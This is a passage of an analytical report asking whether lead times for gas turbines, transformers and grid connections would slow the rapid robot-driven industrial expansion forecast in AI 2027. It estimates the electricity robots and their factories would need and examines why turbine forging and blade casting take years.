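# Lead times for power generation and grid equipment as limits on rapid industrial expansion

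## The dispute over rapid buildout, and how equipment lead times arise

Factories need electricity, and the equipment that generates and delivers it is slow to obtain. The lead time of a gas turbine, a large transformer or a grid connection is the time from ordering it to having it in service. During the AI data-center boom of the mid-2020s, buyers have faced lead times of two to six years. An economy that grows by a few percent a year can plan around such waits. They matter much more to forecasts in which superintelligent AI (AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) directs the building of robots and factories so fast that physical output doubles in a year or less. If each doubling needs a large addition to the power supply, and the equipment for that addition takes several years to arrive, then these forecasts are too fast. How much too fast depends on what the waits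 consist of, because better management and more money shorten only some kinds of waiting.

### The claim in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of this kind, is a fictional but heavily quantified account of the next few years. In the darker of its two endings, the leading American AI company has superintelligence by December 2027. During 2028 the United States and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, set up networks of special economic zones, where the government waives ordinary regulation and an AI acts as central planner. Large numbers of human workers arrive, and the AI uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of factory construction. Most of the new manufacturing capacity goes into building more manufacturing capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million new robots a month.

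The authors estimate that a fully self-sufficient zone economy would double in about a year, and that trade with the ordinary economy would shorten that further. They base this estimate on a few reference points and say they basically agree with a short analysis by the research group Forethought.

Kokotajlo and Lifland, in *Footnotes* to the AI 2027 scenario, compare an AI-directed industrial conversion to the American conversion to war production in the 1940s. They put the AI-directed conversion at about five times the wartime speed, which they call a reasonable guess, though they are very uncertain about it. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, describes a wartime example in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. The government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run, and three years later the plant was finishing a bomber every hour. Alexander credits near-unlimited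 money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories, but does not list electricity among the conditions. He thinks superintelligences would have all the advantages he lists, and might complete in one year a pivot that took 1940s bureaucrats three. That is slower than the fivefold speedup in *Footnotes*, which would cut three years to about seven months. Alexander is himself skeptical of this part of the scenario, though he says he can object only on vague heuristics.

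The other main reference point is Tesla's Shanghai car factory, which Kokotajlo and Lifland compare with the Empire State Building. The building weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. At the same weight per square foot, the factory's 4.5 million square feet would weigh about 590,000 tons. The factory ships some 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it produces its own weight in cars in under five months. This is a fair illustration of how productive an assembly plant can be. It is weaker as an estimate of how fast an industrial economy can copy itself, because the 590,000 tons leaves out the plants that make the steel, glass and battery cells and the power stations that supply the electricity.

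The authors briefly explain where the energy would come from. In their account, the robot economy at first buys or cannibalizes what the human economy already has. By the time it is as large as the human economy and must procure its own energy and raw materials, its factories will have made huge quantities of solar panels and mining robots in anticipation. They also mention fusion as a possibility. Their passage on the robot economy contains no schedule for turbines, transformers or grid connections.

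Power needs aside, the scenario's million robots a month is a very high rate by present standards. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that a shortage of high-precision reducers (gearboxes for robot joints) currently limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times actual output. The scenario's 12 million a year is 24 times that limit. The comparison is loose, since the scenario's robots come in many shapes and superintelligent designers might do without these reducers. Epoch AI also finds more generally that output cannot rise much above its current trend until new factories come online, a limit that is harder to design around.

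AI 2027's authors have revised their dates several times since publication, in both directions. In April 2025, their single most likely year for human-level AI was 2027, while their medians ran from 2028 to 2035. That December, *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found measurable progress running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure the two later raised to about 75 percent. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up scenario written as a recommendation, put superintelligence in 2030 unless governments act to delay it. The latest and most abrupt revision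 came in November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

These revisions concern when the AI arrives. Equipment lead times affect a separate quantity, the time from superintelligence to mass robot production. But the sooner the AI arrives, the more it depends on equipment that other people have already ordered. If superintelligence arrives in 2028 and turbines take four years to deliver, any turbine that reaches a robot factory in the first year will have been ordered around 2024 or 2025 for some other purpose.

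### The objection

The objection appeared within days of the scenario's publication, and much of it came from people who build things. Readers commenting at thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, argued that the scenario left out the physical side of power supply. One asked whether a data center with its own generators would escape the delays. A reply said that leaving the grid avoids the wait for a utility connection, but the builder must still wait for turbines and transformers and allow time for construction, cooling and fuel supply. Another reader suggested that AI companies could outbid everyone else for electricity. The response was that this would work at the margin, but paying higher spot prices doesn't get transformers built.

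Most of that exchange concerned power for AI computing in 2025 to 2027, which is a different problem from power for robot factories afterwards. In a second discussion at thezvi, one reader addressed the robots directly and judged that a terawatt or two of generation could not be built in three years, whether from desert solar with batteries or from nuclear plants, even with every regulation removed. (A terawatt is 1,000 gigawatts, most of current US generating capacity.) The reader granted that the process could run very fast once robots are building robots. The disagreement is therefore about the start, when the machines that would build the new power supply do not exist yet. Another commenter observed that faster railways and cargo fleets are also possible, but that people must build them with the old equipment.

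Supporters of rapid buildout had decent replies. Industrialization has been slow because of legal, coordination and safety constraints that may not apply in a zone run by one planner. Projects that take years at ordinary levels of funding might take less time with far more capital. A rich enough buyer can also renegotiate power contracts that look locked in, or buy the company that holds them.

Neither side offers much evidence. The commenters are anonymous, nobody shows a calculation, and the terawatt figure comes with no derivation. The objection assumes that the buildout needs a large amount of new power supply early on, that some indispensable piece of that supply has a lead time longer than the buildout allows, and that superintelligent direction cannot shorten that lead time by much. Each assumption can be checked. The first is the easiest to overlook. A car plant that switches to making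 robots already has a grid connection, and Alexander expects the first stage to happen in such plants. The objection is therefore weak for converted factories, unless they use far more power than before, but much stronger for the new factories that follow.

### From generator to factory

Electricity passes through a series of machines on its way to a factory, and a buyer of new power supply may need to order all of them.

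In a gas-fired power station, a turbine turns a generator, which produces alternating current at perhaps 20 kilovolts. That voltage is too low to send power far. The power a line loses as heat rises with the square of the current, and a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. Sending 500 megawatts at 20 kilovolts takes about 14,000 amperes in each of the three conductors. At 400 kilovolts it takes about 720, a twentieth as much, which reduces the loss in the same wire to one four-hundredth. A generator step-up transformer beside the generator therefore raises the voltage to that of the transmission line. It has a pair of copper windings around a steel core. A plant of this size needs a large power transformer, a custom-built unit that can weigh hundreds of tons.

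The transmission line carries the power to a substation near the customer, where other transformers bring the voltage back down in one or more steps. Each junction has switchgear, which consists of circuit breakers, disconnecting switches and the metal bars that join them. A breaker has to cut off a short circuit in a fraction of a second, before the fault destroys the transformer behind it, and no operator will energize a plant without one. Inside the factory, smaller transformers and switchboards lower the voltage to the few hundred volts that most machines use.

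A chain of this kind can deliver only as much power as its most limited part can carry. A 500-megawatt generator behind a line that can carry 300 megawatts supplies only 300, and the factory gets nothing if the step-up transformer has not arrived. On-site generation, a power plant beside the customer, removes the long transmission line and sometimes a transformer or two, but it still needs generators and switchgear. Solar panels, which factories already make in enormous numbers, replace the turbine, but a large solar plant still needs transformers and switchgear, as well as inverters to turn direct current into alternating current.

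To work out how much of this equipment a factory needs, we have to distinguish capacity from energy. Capacity is the most power a plant can deliver at any moment, measured in megawatts or gigawatts. Energy is power delivered over time, measured in megawatt-hours or gigawatt-hours. A 500-megawatt gas plant running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year would deliver 4,380 gigawatt-hours. If it actually delivers 2,628 gigawatt-hours, its average output is 300 megawatts and its capacity factor, the average output divided by the capacity, is 0.6. A solar plant in a sunny place with a capacity factor of 0.25 would need a capacity of 1,200 megawatts to deliver the same energy over the year, and a factory relying on it at night would also need batteries.

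The gas plant would have a higher capacity factor if customers wanted more of its power, but the solar plant is limited by sunlight. Engineers size transformers and lines for the highest flow they must carry, not the average. Without batteries on the panels' side of the transformer, the solar plant in this example therefore needs more than twice the transformer capacity of the gas plant for the same yearly energy. This means a gigawatt of solar and a gigawatt of gas are not interchangeable in estimates of how fast power supply can grow.

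### What a lead time consists of

A buyer who orders a large transformer first waits for a slot, the date when the factory has room to start work. The transformer is then built, transported, installed, and tested before it enters service. Published lead times cover different spans, and many end at delivery, which leaves out the months of installation and testing.

In a boom, the wait for a slot can be most of the total. Let B be the manufacturer's backlog, the firm orders it has accepted but not yet delivered, and let m be the number of units it delivers each year. If output stays constant and the factory serves customers in order, a new customer waits until the factory has delivered everything ahead:

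W = B/m

With 100 units on order and 20 made a year, the wait is 5 years. B includes the units already on the factory floor, so W runs from order to delivery and covers the new unit's own manufacture as well as the wait for a slot. (It cannot fall below the manufacturing time, however short the queue.)

Manufacturers with long backlogs usually try to expand, and then the calculation changes. Suppose output grows continuously at a rate g, so that after t years the factory is delivering m·e^(gt) units a year. By time W it has delivered m(e^(gW) − 1)/g units in all. Setting this equal to B and solving for W gives:

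W = ln(1 + gB/m)/g

For the same 100 orders and a starting output of 20 units a year, with g = 0.5, gB/m is 2.5, the logarithm of 3.5 is about 1.25, and the wait is about 2.5 years. By then the factory is making 70 units a year. A continuous rate of 0.5 compounds to 65 percent growth over twelve months. A manufacturer that instead raised its output by 50 percent once, at the start of each new year, would take 3.1 years to clear the same backlog.

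| Growth rate g (per year) | Rise in output over 12 months | Wait for a new order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5.0 years |
| 0.1 | 11% | 4.1 years |
| 0.25 | 28% | 3.2 years |
| 0.5 | 65% | 2.5 years |
| 1 | 172% | 1.8 years |
| 2 | 639% | 1.2 years |

Modest growth shortens a long wait considerably, but each further increase in growth helps less. To cut the wait to one year through steady growth, the factory would have to raise its production rate about fourteenfold during that year. A fivefold increase would be enough if it happened on the first day, but factories usually cannot expand that quickly.

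The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that growth begins at once. A manufacturer that needs new buildings, winding machines or trained workers may deliver at the old rate for some time first. Suppose the expansion takes two years to begin. The factory delivers 40 units in that time, and growth at g = 0.5 clears the remaining 60 in another 1.8 years. The wait is 3.8 years instead of 2.5. Epoch AI finds the same lag in robot production, one step further down the supply chain.

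The backlog of firm orders can understate or overstate the real wait. Manufacturers also sell slot reservations, which are paid claims on future output that have not yet become orders. If customers hold 40 reservations on top of the 100 orders, and use all of them, the newcomer waits 7 years at constant output instead of 5. But nervous buyers may also order from several manufacturers at once, intending to cancel all but one. If 30 of the 100 orders are such duplicates, the real wait is 3.5 years. Nobody outside the companies can easily tell which case applies. New orders lengthen the wait for later buyers but do not delay those already in line. If customers place 30 orders a year with a factory that makes 20, the quoted wait rises by six months every year.

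### Why a long queue can hide a short job

An equipment lead time includes the wait for a production slot as well as the time needed to make the unit, so a product with a five-year lead time may take only months to make. For example, two factories might each have 100 units on order and deliver 20 a year, so both would quote five years. In the first, a unit takes three months to make, so about 5 are in production at any time, 95 orders have not been started, and a new order waits 4.75 years for a slot. In the second, a unit takes two years, so 40 are in production, 60 orders have not been started, and a new order waits three years.

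What superintelligent direction could do depends heavily on this distinction. At the first factory, a government that moved one order to the front would have its unit in three months. At the second, it would still wait two years, and could shorten the wait only by changing the manufacturing process. Lead times from years when business was slack can help tell such cases apart. If a product that now takes four years took one year before the boom, most of the present wait is queue. Gas turbine makers, for instance, have sold years of output ahead, but the size of that backlog is not a measure of how long a turbine takes to build.

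Going to the front of the line helps a buyer who wants a few units, but it does much less for a mass buildout. A buyer who wants 200 units from a factory that makes 20 a year will wait ten years for the last of them, even if that buyer displaces every other customer. With output growing at g = 0.5, the last one arrives after about 3.6 years. Money and political power can reassign existing production slots, which is what the optimistic commenters meant when they spoke of outbidding other industries. Adding slots requires more factories or better use of existing ones. Reassignment could be enough for a small first wave of robot plants, but an economy that doubles every year would soon need more equipment than the old customers ever had on order.

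### Parallel tasks and the critical path

A power project involves many waits, and it is tempting to add them up. That gives far too long an answer, because most of them run at the same time. Take an imaginary gas plant built to serve a new factory, with durations chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Task | Months | Cannot begin until |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine, order to delivery | 48 | the project starts |
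| Step-up transformer, order to delivery | 36 | the project starts |
| Transmission line and substation | 40 | the project starts |
| Site works and foundations | 18 | the project starts |
| Installation | 8 | turbine, transformer and site are ready |
| Testing | 4 | installation and line are complete |

The durations add up to 154 months, almost 13 years, but the plant enters service after 60 months. That is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another: the turbine (48 months), installation (8) and testing (4). The transformer could arrive a year late, and the line could be finished 16 months late, without delaying the plant.

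Now suppose a superintelligent planner obtains a turbine in 12 months instead of 48. The plant enters service after 48 months, only one year sooner, because the project must still wait 36 months for the transformer. If the planner also obtains a transformer in 12 months, the line becomes the limiting item and the plant enters service after 44 months. Cutting the two lead times by a total of five years brings completion forward by 16 months.

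The waits for turbines, transformers and power lines overlap, so a critic of rapid buildout who adds them together counts the same months more than once. An optimist might show that AI could halve one notorious wait, but how much time that saves on the whole project depends on the next-longest wait.

Permitting lengthens a project only when other work has to wait for it. Two years of permitting that run alongside a four-year turbine order add nothing to the schedule, so a special economic zone that abolished the permits would not speed up that project. But if lenders will not pay for a turbine until the permit is in hand, the two years come first, and a plant that would have taken 60 months takes 84.

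## How much electricity robots and their factories would use

Making a million humanoid robots a month for a year, and running all of them, would add an average load of between 3 and 21 gigawatts. For comparison, US data centers drew about 22 gigawatts in 2024. It is therefore doubtful that the robots themselves would need as much new electricity early on as the objection to rapid buildout assumes. Doubling the mills, smelters and factories that make everything else would take more than 1,000 gigawatts worldwide.

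AI 2027 describes a production rate of a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. That is about 900 times the number of humanoids shipped in 2025, which the research firm Omdia put at an estimated 13,318, as cited in Techstrong's *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (2026). The robots would create four electrical loads: running them, running the AI that controls them, making them, and building the factories that make them.

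### Running the robots

A humanoid robot draws about as much power as a desktop computer. *Stay Seated* (2026), a paper on teaching a Unitree G1 to push itself around on an office chair, reports that the robot drew 111 watts from its battery while standing still and 101 watts while sitting, based on a single 60-second trial of each posture. The G1 is small, at about 35 kg, so these figures are probably close to the minimum for a humanoid robot.

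Larger robots draw more power when they work. Tesla's 2022 Optimus prototype weighed 73 kg and used 100 watts sitting and 500 watts walking briskly, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Unveils its Optimus Robot Prototype, Costs Less than $20,000* (2022). The Figure 03 has a 2.3 kilowatt-hour (kWh) battery that lasts five hours "at peak performance", according to Figure AI's *F.03 Battery Development*, an average of 460 watts. Boston Dynamics' specification sheet for the 90 kg Atlas, *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2025), doesn't give the battery's capacity, but it lists four hours of battery life, or two with heavy lifting, so heavy lifting evidently doubles the power draw. All of these figures except the G1 measurement are manufacturers' claims, and they don't come from a common test.

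A robot's electricity use depends as much on its working hours as on its wattage. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie puts a G1's electricity bill at $82 a year for eight hours a day at 14 cents per kWh, which works out to 586 kWh a year, or 200 watts while the robot works. RethinkX's *How much electricity would a billion robots require* (2026) assumes 10 kWh per robot per day, which is 3,650 kWh a year, or 417 watts around the clock. RethinkX's figure is about six times Wood Mackenzie's because it assumes three times the hours and about twice the wattage. Ciris (2025) falls in between, with 3 to 5 kWh for a day of 12 to 16 hours.

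Both cases assume that robots work around the clock, because a central planner trying to expand industry quickly would be unlikely to leave them idle for 16 hours a day, and Atlas can already swap its own battery in three minutes. The low case uses Wood Mackenzie's 200 watts per robot, and the high case uses 500 watts, which is Figure's 460 watts plus some charging loss. Twelve million robots would draw 2.4 to 6 GW.

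### Running the AI that controls them

The battery figures already include any onboard computer. One current example, Nvidia's Jetson Thor, runs within 130 watts according to Maheshwari (2025), *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*, and at 40 to 130 watts according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor 'Robot Brain' Is Now Available*. The low case still adds 40 watts per robot, although this counts some computing twice.

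The high case assumes that each robot needs much more computing. EVWire's *Tesla AI5 taped out, Elon Musk shares first look photo* estimates that Tesla's next computer, designed for its cars, could draw up to 800 watts under heavy load, though Tesla is trying to bring this closer to 250. An 800-watt computer on top of a 460-watt body would empty Figure's battery in under two hours, so designers would probably leave the heavy computing in a data center. Giving each robot its own data-center processor would require similar power, since a single Nvidia H100 is rated at 700 watts before cooling. This is a high estimate, because one processor can usually serve several robots. The high case adds 800 watts per robot, and the range for 12 million robots is 0.5 to 9.6 GW.

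This is the least certain of the four loads. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but video, reasoning and agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. Nobody knows which effect would be larger for a robot that a superintelligence directs minute by minute.

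The estimate leaves out the electricity used by the superintelligent planner, on the assumption that it would run in data centers that companies are already building. Those data centers may not be enough, because a forecast based on today's chip orders could miss uses such as an AI that designs factories and instructs millions of workers. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates energy use from hypothetical amounts of AI work rather than from planned data centers.

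### Making the robots

A product's embodied energy is the energy used to mine and refine its materials and to manufacture it. Analysts usually report it as primary energy, which counts the fuel a power station burns and not just the electricity it produces.

Batteries have the best data. *Comparative life cycle assessment of lithium-ion, sodium-ion, and solid-state* (2024) puts lithium-ion cells at 296 to 624 kWh of primary energy per kWh of storage. Most of this energy is used before the cell factory stage. In Assembly's *Future Battery Cell Factories May Consume Less Amounts of Electricity*, Florian Degen gives 20 to 40 kWh per kWh of storage for the factory stage. Degen led the analysis in *Energy consumption of current and future production of lithium-ion and post lithium-ion* (Degen, Winter and colleagues, 2023). Even if all of that is electricity, generating it takes perhaps 50 to 100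 kWh of primary energy, about a third of the total at most. The low case assumes one 2.3 kWh pack per robot, and the high case assumes two, so that one can charge while the other is in use.

There is much less evidence on the energy needed to make the rest of the robot. Hertwich, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Critical Review of Climate and Resource Costs and Benefits of Machinery*, expect service robots to add to the demand for machines, and describe gaps in research on the resources machines require. New steel takes roughly 25 megajoules per kilogram and new aluminum roughly 200. Recycled metal takes less, as *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) also shows for steel and aluminum. The low case assumes 60 kg of parts at 50 megajoules per kilogram, and the high case 80 kg at 200, as if the whole body were new aluminum. The magnets in the motors take more than 200 megajoules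 per kilogram, but they are a small part of the weight.

Chips weigh very little but take a lot of energy to make for their size. A chip factory uses very roughly one to three kWh of electricity per square centimeter of advanced silicon. The high allowance of 1,000 kWh of primary energy would cover more than 100 square centimeters, far more than the area of a robot's main processor.

| Primary energy per robot (kWh) | Low | High |
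|---|---|---|
| Battery | 680 | 2,870 |
| Metals, motors and other parts | 830 | 4,440 |
| Chips and electronics | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total, rounded | 1,600 | 8,300 |

Making twelve million robots would take 19 to 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) of primary energy, but much of this is coal and gas that furnaces burn directly, which puts no load on the grid. The rest goes to power stations, which turn roughly 40 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity. The low case assumes that half of the primary energy goes to power stations, which makes electricity 20 percent of the total, and the high case assumes that all of it does, which makes electricity 40 percent. Making the robots would therefore take 4 to 40 TWh of electricity, an average of 0.4 to 4.5 GW over a year.

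A robot working around the clock takes two to nine months to use as much electricity as was used to make it. This is consistent with ABB's internal studies of ordinary industrial robots, which found that the electricity robots use in operation causes over 70 percent of customers' robot-related carbon emissions, according to Industry EMEA's *Standard for energy measurement of industrial robots*.

### Building the factories

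Twelve million robots a year at 70 kg each would weigh 840,000 tons, a little over half the weight of the cars that Tesla's Shanghai plant ships annually (about 1.5 million tons). The number of machines looks far more daunting, because Figure designed its first production line for up to 12,000 humanoids a year and the scenario would need a thousand lines of that size.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate for the Shanghai plant implies about 0.4 tons of building for each ton of yearly output. At that ratio, the robot assembly plants would weigh about 330,000 tons. The low case assumes mostly concrete with some steel, at 5 megajoules per kilogram, for a total of half a terawatt-hour (TWh) of primary energy. It leaves out the plants that make gearboxes, motors and battery cells. To account for them, the high case assumes ten times the weight, and 20 megajoules per kilogram because much of that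 weight is machinery, for a total of 18 TWh.

Assuming the same electricity shares as before, building the factories takes an average of 0.01 to 0.8 GW over the year. The low figure is little more than a guess, but making it ten times higher would hardly change the low total.

### A million robots a month, compared with data centers

| Average load with 12 million robots at work (GW) | Low | High |
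|---|---|---|
| Running the robots | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Running the AI that controls them | 0.5 | 9.6 |
| Making the robots | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| Building the factories | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Total | 3.3 | 21 |

These totals apply at the end of the year, when all 12 million robots are at work. The load would be smaller earlier in the year.

Data centers are the natural comparison because utilities and equipment makers are already struggling to keep up with their demand. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. It forecasts 649 TWh for 2030, with a range of 521 to 843. Average load would grow from 22 GW to 74 GW. The low robot case would add as much load as less than five months of this growth, and the high case as much as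 about two and a half years of it.

The IEA puts data centers' worldwide electricity use at 485 TWh in 2025 and 950 TWh in 2030. Its 2030 forecast has barely changed since 2025, when *Energy demand from AI* gave 945 TWh. Smith and colleagues' forecast for the United States fits poorly with the IEA's, since it equals two-thirds of the IEA's world total for 2030. They report that in early 2025 the IEA forecast only about 430 TWh for US data centers in 2030. One possible reason for the gap is that their main forecast, for lack of better data, assigns the world's entire supply of custom AI chips to the United States.

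Under either forecast, 12 million robots would use less power than data centers in 2030. Supplying the high case, an average of 21 GW, would take 35 GW of gas plants at a capacity factor of 0.6, or 84 GW of solar at 0.25. The low case would take about 5.5 GW of gas or 13 GW of solar. Smith and colleagues assume that data centers use about half of the connection capacity they request, so 74 GW of load would need 148 GW of connections. Robots might need less spare capacity because they can charge at different times.

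### A billion robots

By the same arithmetic, a billion robots made in a single year would need 280 to 1,750 GW. Running the robots would take 200 to 500 GW, running the AI that controls them 40 to 800 GW, manufacturing them about 37 to 380 GW, and building the factories 1 to 70 GW. Spreading production over several years would reduce the power needed for manufacturing and factory construction, but not for running the robots and their AI.

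RethinkX estimates that just running a billion robots would take roughly 3,650 TWh a year, an average of 417 GW. Wood Mackenzie compares the demand from a billion humanoids to South Korea's entire electricity generation, which is only about a sixth of RethinkX's figure. RethinkX concludes that electricity won't limit the number of robots, because solar output has doubled roughly every three years and the fleet would arrive over a decade or two. This is reasonable at that pace, but it does not apply to a forecast in which the number of robots doubles every year, because their demand would outgrow a power source that doubles every three.

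Materials also begin to matter at this scale. A billion robots at 70 kg each weigh 70 million tons, about as much as the world's annual production of new aluminum. Existing mills could supply the metal for twelve million robots with little disruption. Building a billion aluminum-bodied robots in one year would require new smelters, which would increase the demand for heavy industry.

### Doubling all manufacturing

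World electricity consumption was 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. Industry uses roughly two-fifths of that, or about 11,000 TWh, mostly for manufacturing but also for mining and some other activities. Industry also burns a lot of fuel. The IEA equates 13 exajoules with 3 percent of the world's final energy consumption, which implies a total near 430 exajoules, or 120,000 TWh. Industry accounts for somewhat more than a third of this, perhaps 44,000 TWh, of which about 33,000 TWh is heat and fuel.

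If the world built a second copy of its industry with the same processes, it would need another 11,000 TWh of electricity a year. The IEA thinks AI could cut energy costs in energy-intensive industries by 3 to 10 percentage points. If that meant 10 percent less electricity, the new industry would need 9,900 TWh a year, or 1,130 GW on average. The high case assumes that half of the new industry's heat and fuel comes from electricity, which is plausible if most of the new energy supply is solar. That raises the total to about 27,500 TWh a year, nearly as much electricity as the world uses now. Heat pumps and more efficient furnaces would lower it somewhat.

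| | TWh a year | Average load (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million robots, low case | 29 | 3.3 |
| 12 million robots, high case | 184 | 21 |
| US data centers, 2024 | 192 | 22 |
| World data centers, 2025 | 485 | 55 |
| US data centers, 2030 forecast | 649 | 74 |
| World data centers, 2030 forecast | 950 | 108 |
| Doubling US industry, same processes | 1,000 | 114 |
| A billion robots, low case | 2,400 | 280 |
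| All US generation, 2025 | 4,430 | 506 |
| Doubling world industry, low case | 9,900 | 1,130 |
| A billion robots, high case | 15,300 | 1,750 |
| Doubling world industry, high case | 27,500 | 3,140 |
| World electricity use, 2025 | 28,600 | 3,265 |

The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* projects that renewable output will rise by about 1,000 TWh a year, including over 600 TWh from solar. Doubling world industry would use up ten years of that growth even in the low case. Twelve million robots would use 3 to 18 percent of one year's growth.

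If the special economic zones in AI 2027 started with only 1 percent of world industry, they could double with an extra 110 TWh of electricity a year, or 13 GW. If they kept doubling every year with the same processes, the fifth year alone would add about 200 GW of load. Electricity would therefore become a problem a few years into the expansion, or sooner if the zones started out much larger.

### What could overturn this

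The first tens of millions of robots could be a modest load or a large one. Fifty million robots made in one year would need 14 GW in the low case, which is less than US data centers use today, but 87 GW in the high case, which is more than those data centers are likely to use in 2030. Heavy industry is more certain to be a large load, since no plausible efficiency gain would make the electricity needed to double world industry small.

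The AI that controls the robots accounts for almost half of that high figure. If each robot needed 6 kW of computing, equivalent to about eight H100s running full time, the computing for 12 million robots would draw as much power as all US data centers are forecast to draw in 2030. The energy used to make the robots matters much less. Even if the high estimate for it were three times too low, 12 million robots would need only 9 GW more.

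The scenario's robots also come in many shapes, and most machines that do heavy work use more power than a humanoid. By Wood Mackenzie's figures, the world's 5 million industrial robots use 78 TWh a year, an average of 1.8 kW each. Twelve million such robots would draw 21 GW just to run. Construction and mining machines use even more power. If only 1 percent of the 12 million were electric excavators averaging 50 kW, they would add 6 GW, as much as all the humanoids in the high case.

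The largest uncertainty is how much electricity the robots' equipment would use. A robot at a lathe or a furnace uses a few hundred watts, and the equipment beside it may use a hundred times more. US industry buys roughly 1,000 TWh of electricity a year and the country has nearly 13 million manufacturing workers, so the average over the whole year is about 9 kW per worker. But people work only about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. A robot using similar equipment at the same rate around the clock would need about 38 kW. Twelve million such robots would need about 460 GW, close to the combined average output of all US power plants.

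This is an extreme case because aluminum smelters and chemical plants, which use enormous amounts of power and employ few people, pull the average up. Robot assembly takes much less power, and robots that pour concrete or lay cable need no furnaces. But the calculation shows that the robots' own consumption is a poor guide to how much electricity their work would take.

Some of that electricity would not need new equipment. A converted factory where robots run the existing machines through the night uses more energy without needing a larger grid connection, although power plants have to run for longer to supply it.

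## Why gas turbine orders wait years

A buyer who ordered a heavy-duty gas turbine, the large kind that power stations use, from GE Vernova in July 2026 could expect it to leave the factory in early 2031. Manufacturing takes one to two years, and the order spends the rest of the time in a queue. GE Vernova is the largest manufacturer and has the longest queue, but its two main rivals, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, have also sold several years of future output.

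### The rotor

In a gas turbine, a compressor squeezes air, burners heat the air by burning fuel in it, and the hot gas drives several rows of blades. These blades are on the same rotor as the compressor's blades, and the rotor also turns the generator. On a 60-hertz grid, a large machine's rotor spins 3,600 times a minute. At that speed, a kilogram of metal 1.5 meters from the axis pulls outward with a force of more than 20 tons, so a small flaw in a disk can grow into a crack and destroy the machine.

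Manufacturers therefore make the rotor slowly. They forge its disks by pressing hot metal into shape. According to a GE brochure, most of the company's compressor rotors consist of separately forged disks. GE X-rays each disk for flaws and balances it, then bolts the disks together and balances the whole rotor. According to *Steel Forgings for Turbines and Generators*, a handbook chapter from the standards body ASTM, concerns about rotor safety led steelmakers to introduce vacuum degassing, which draws dissolved gas out of molten steel, and to develop ultrasonic inspection of thick forgings.

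GE's *Planning for your 7F plant's future?*, a guide for owners replacing an older turbine's rotor, allows about a year for GE to procure, manufacture and test the parts. This is probably the best public guide to how long the work takes. Getting time on a forging press may take longer. In *Turbine Tuesday*, the blogger dylanmorri reports, without citing a source, two-year queues for the presses that forge large rotor disks, with toolmaking and material tests still to follow. The blog also says that three companies, Wyman-Gordon, Howmet Aerospace and Weber Metals, own all the American presses of 20,000 tons or more.

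Finding another forge is hard. In POWER Magazine's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix*, two experts from the research institute EPRI point out that few companies worldwide can make large forgings, and that many of them already supply several turbine makers. A manufacturer that signs up a new forge may just be taking capacity from a rival.

### The blades

The first rows of turbine blades work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. They survive because cool air flows through channels inside them, a ceramic coating slows the heat, and each blade is a single crystal of nickel alloy. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and under heat and load it slowly stretches and cracks along the boundaries between them.

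To make such a blade, a foundry molds wax around a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling channels, then repeatedly dips the wax in ceramic slurry to build a hard shell. It melts out the wax, pours in the alloy under vacuum, and moves the mold slowly out of the furnace so that one crystal grows from end to end. Workers then dissolve the core, machine the blade, drill its cooling holes and coat it.

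Hepher, Singh and Lampert report for Reuters that foundries may scrap half or more of what they cast. A foundry that cut its scrap from half to a quarter would ship 50 percent more blades from the same furnaces. BloombergQuint's *A Bottleneck Over an Engine Part Turns Jets Into 'Gliders'* describes how late castings and forgings held up a new jet engine, leading its maker, CFM, to send teams of experts to its suppliers. A CFM executive said the cause was poor first-time yield for a very small number of parts, not the technology.

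Four companies dominate Western production of turbine blades and vanes, according to Business Report's *AI boom spins up demand for turbine makers*: Howmet Aerospace, Precision Castparts, Consolidated Precision Products (CPP) and Doncasters. They also supply jet engine makers, and airlines have long backlogs of their own. Howmet is a major supplier of both blades and large forgings, as is Berkshire Hathaway, which owns Precision Castparts and Wyman-Gordon. GE's jet engine business, now separate from GE Vernova, has moved to buy CPP to protect itself against disruption at the larger foundries. If regulators allow the deal, CPP will belong to a company that competes with power turbine makers for castings.

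An investment firm's article, *Why Casting Is the Hidden Bottleneck in Aerospace & Defense* (2026), says some aerospace castings have lead times of over a year. It argues that a company can expand machining by buying machines and assembly by hiring workers, but that casting is much harder to speed up.

### From parts to a working plant

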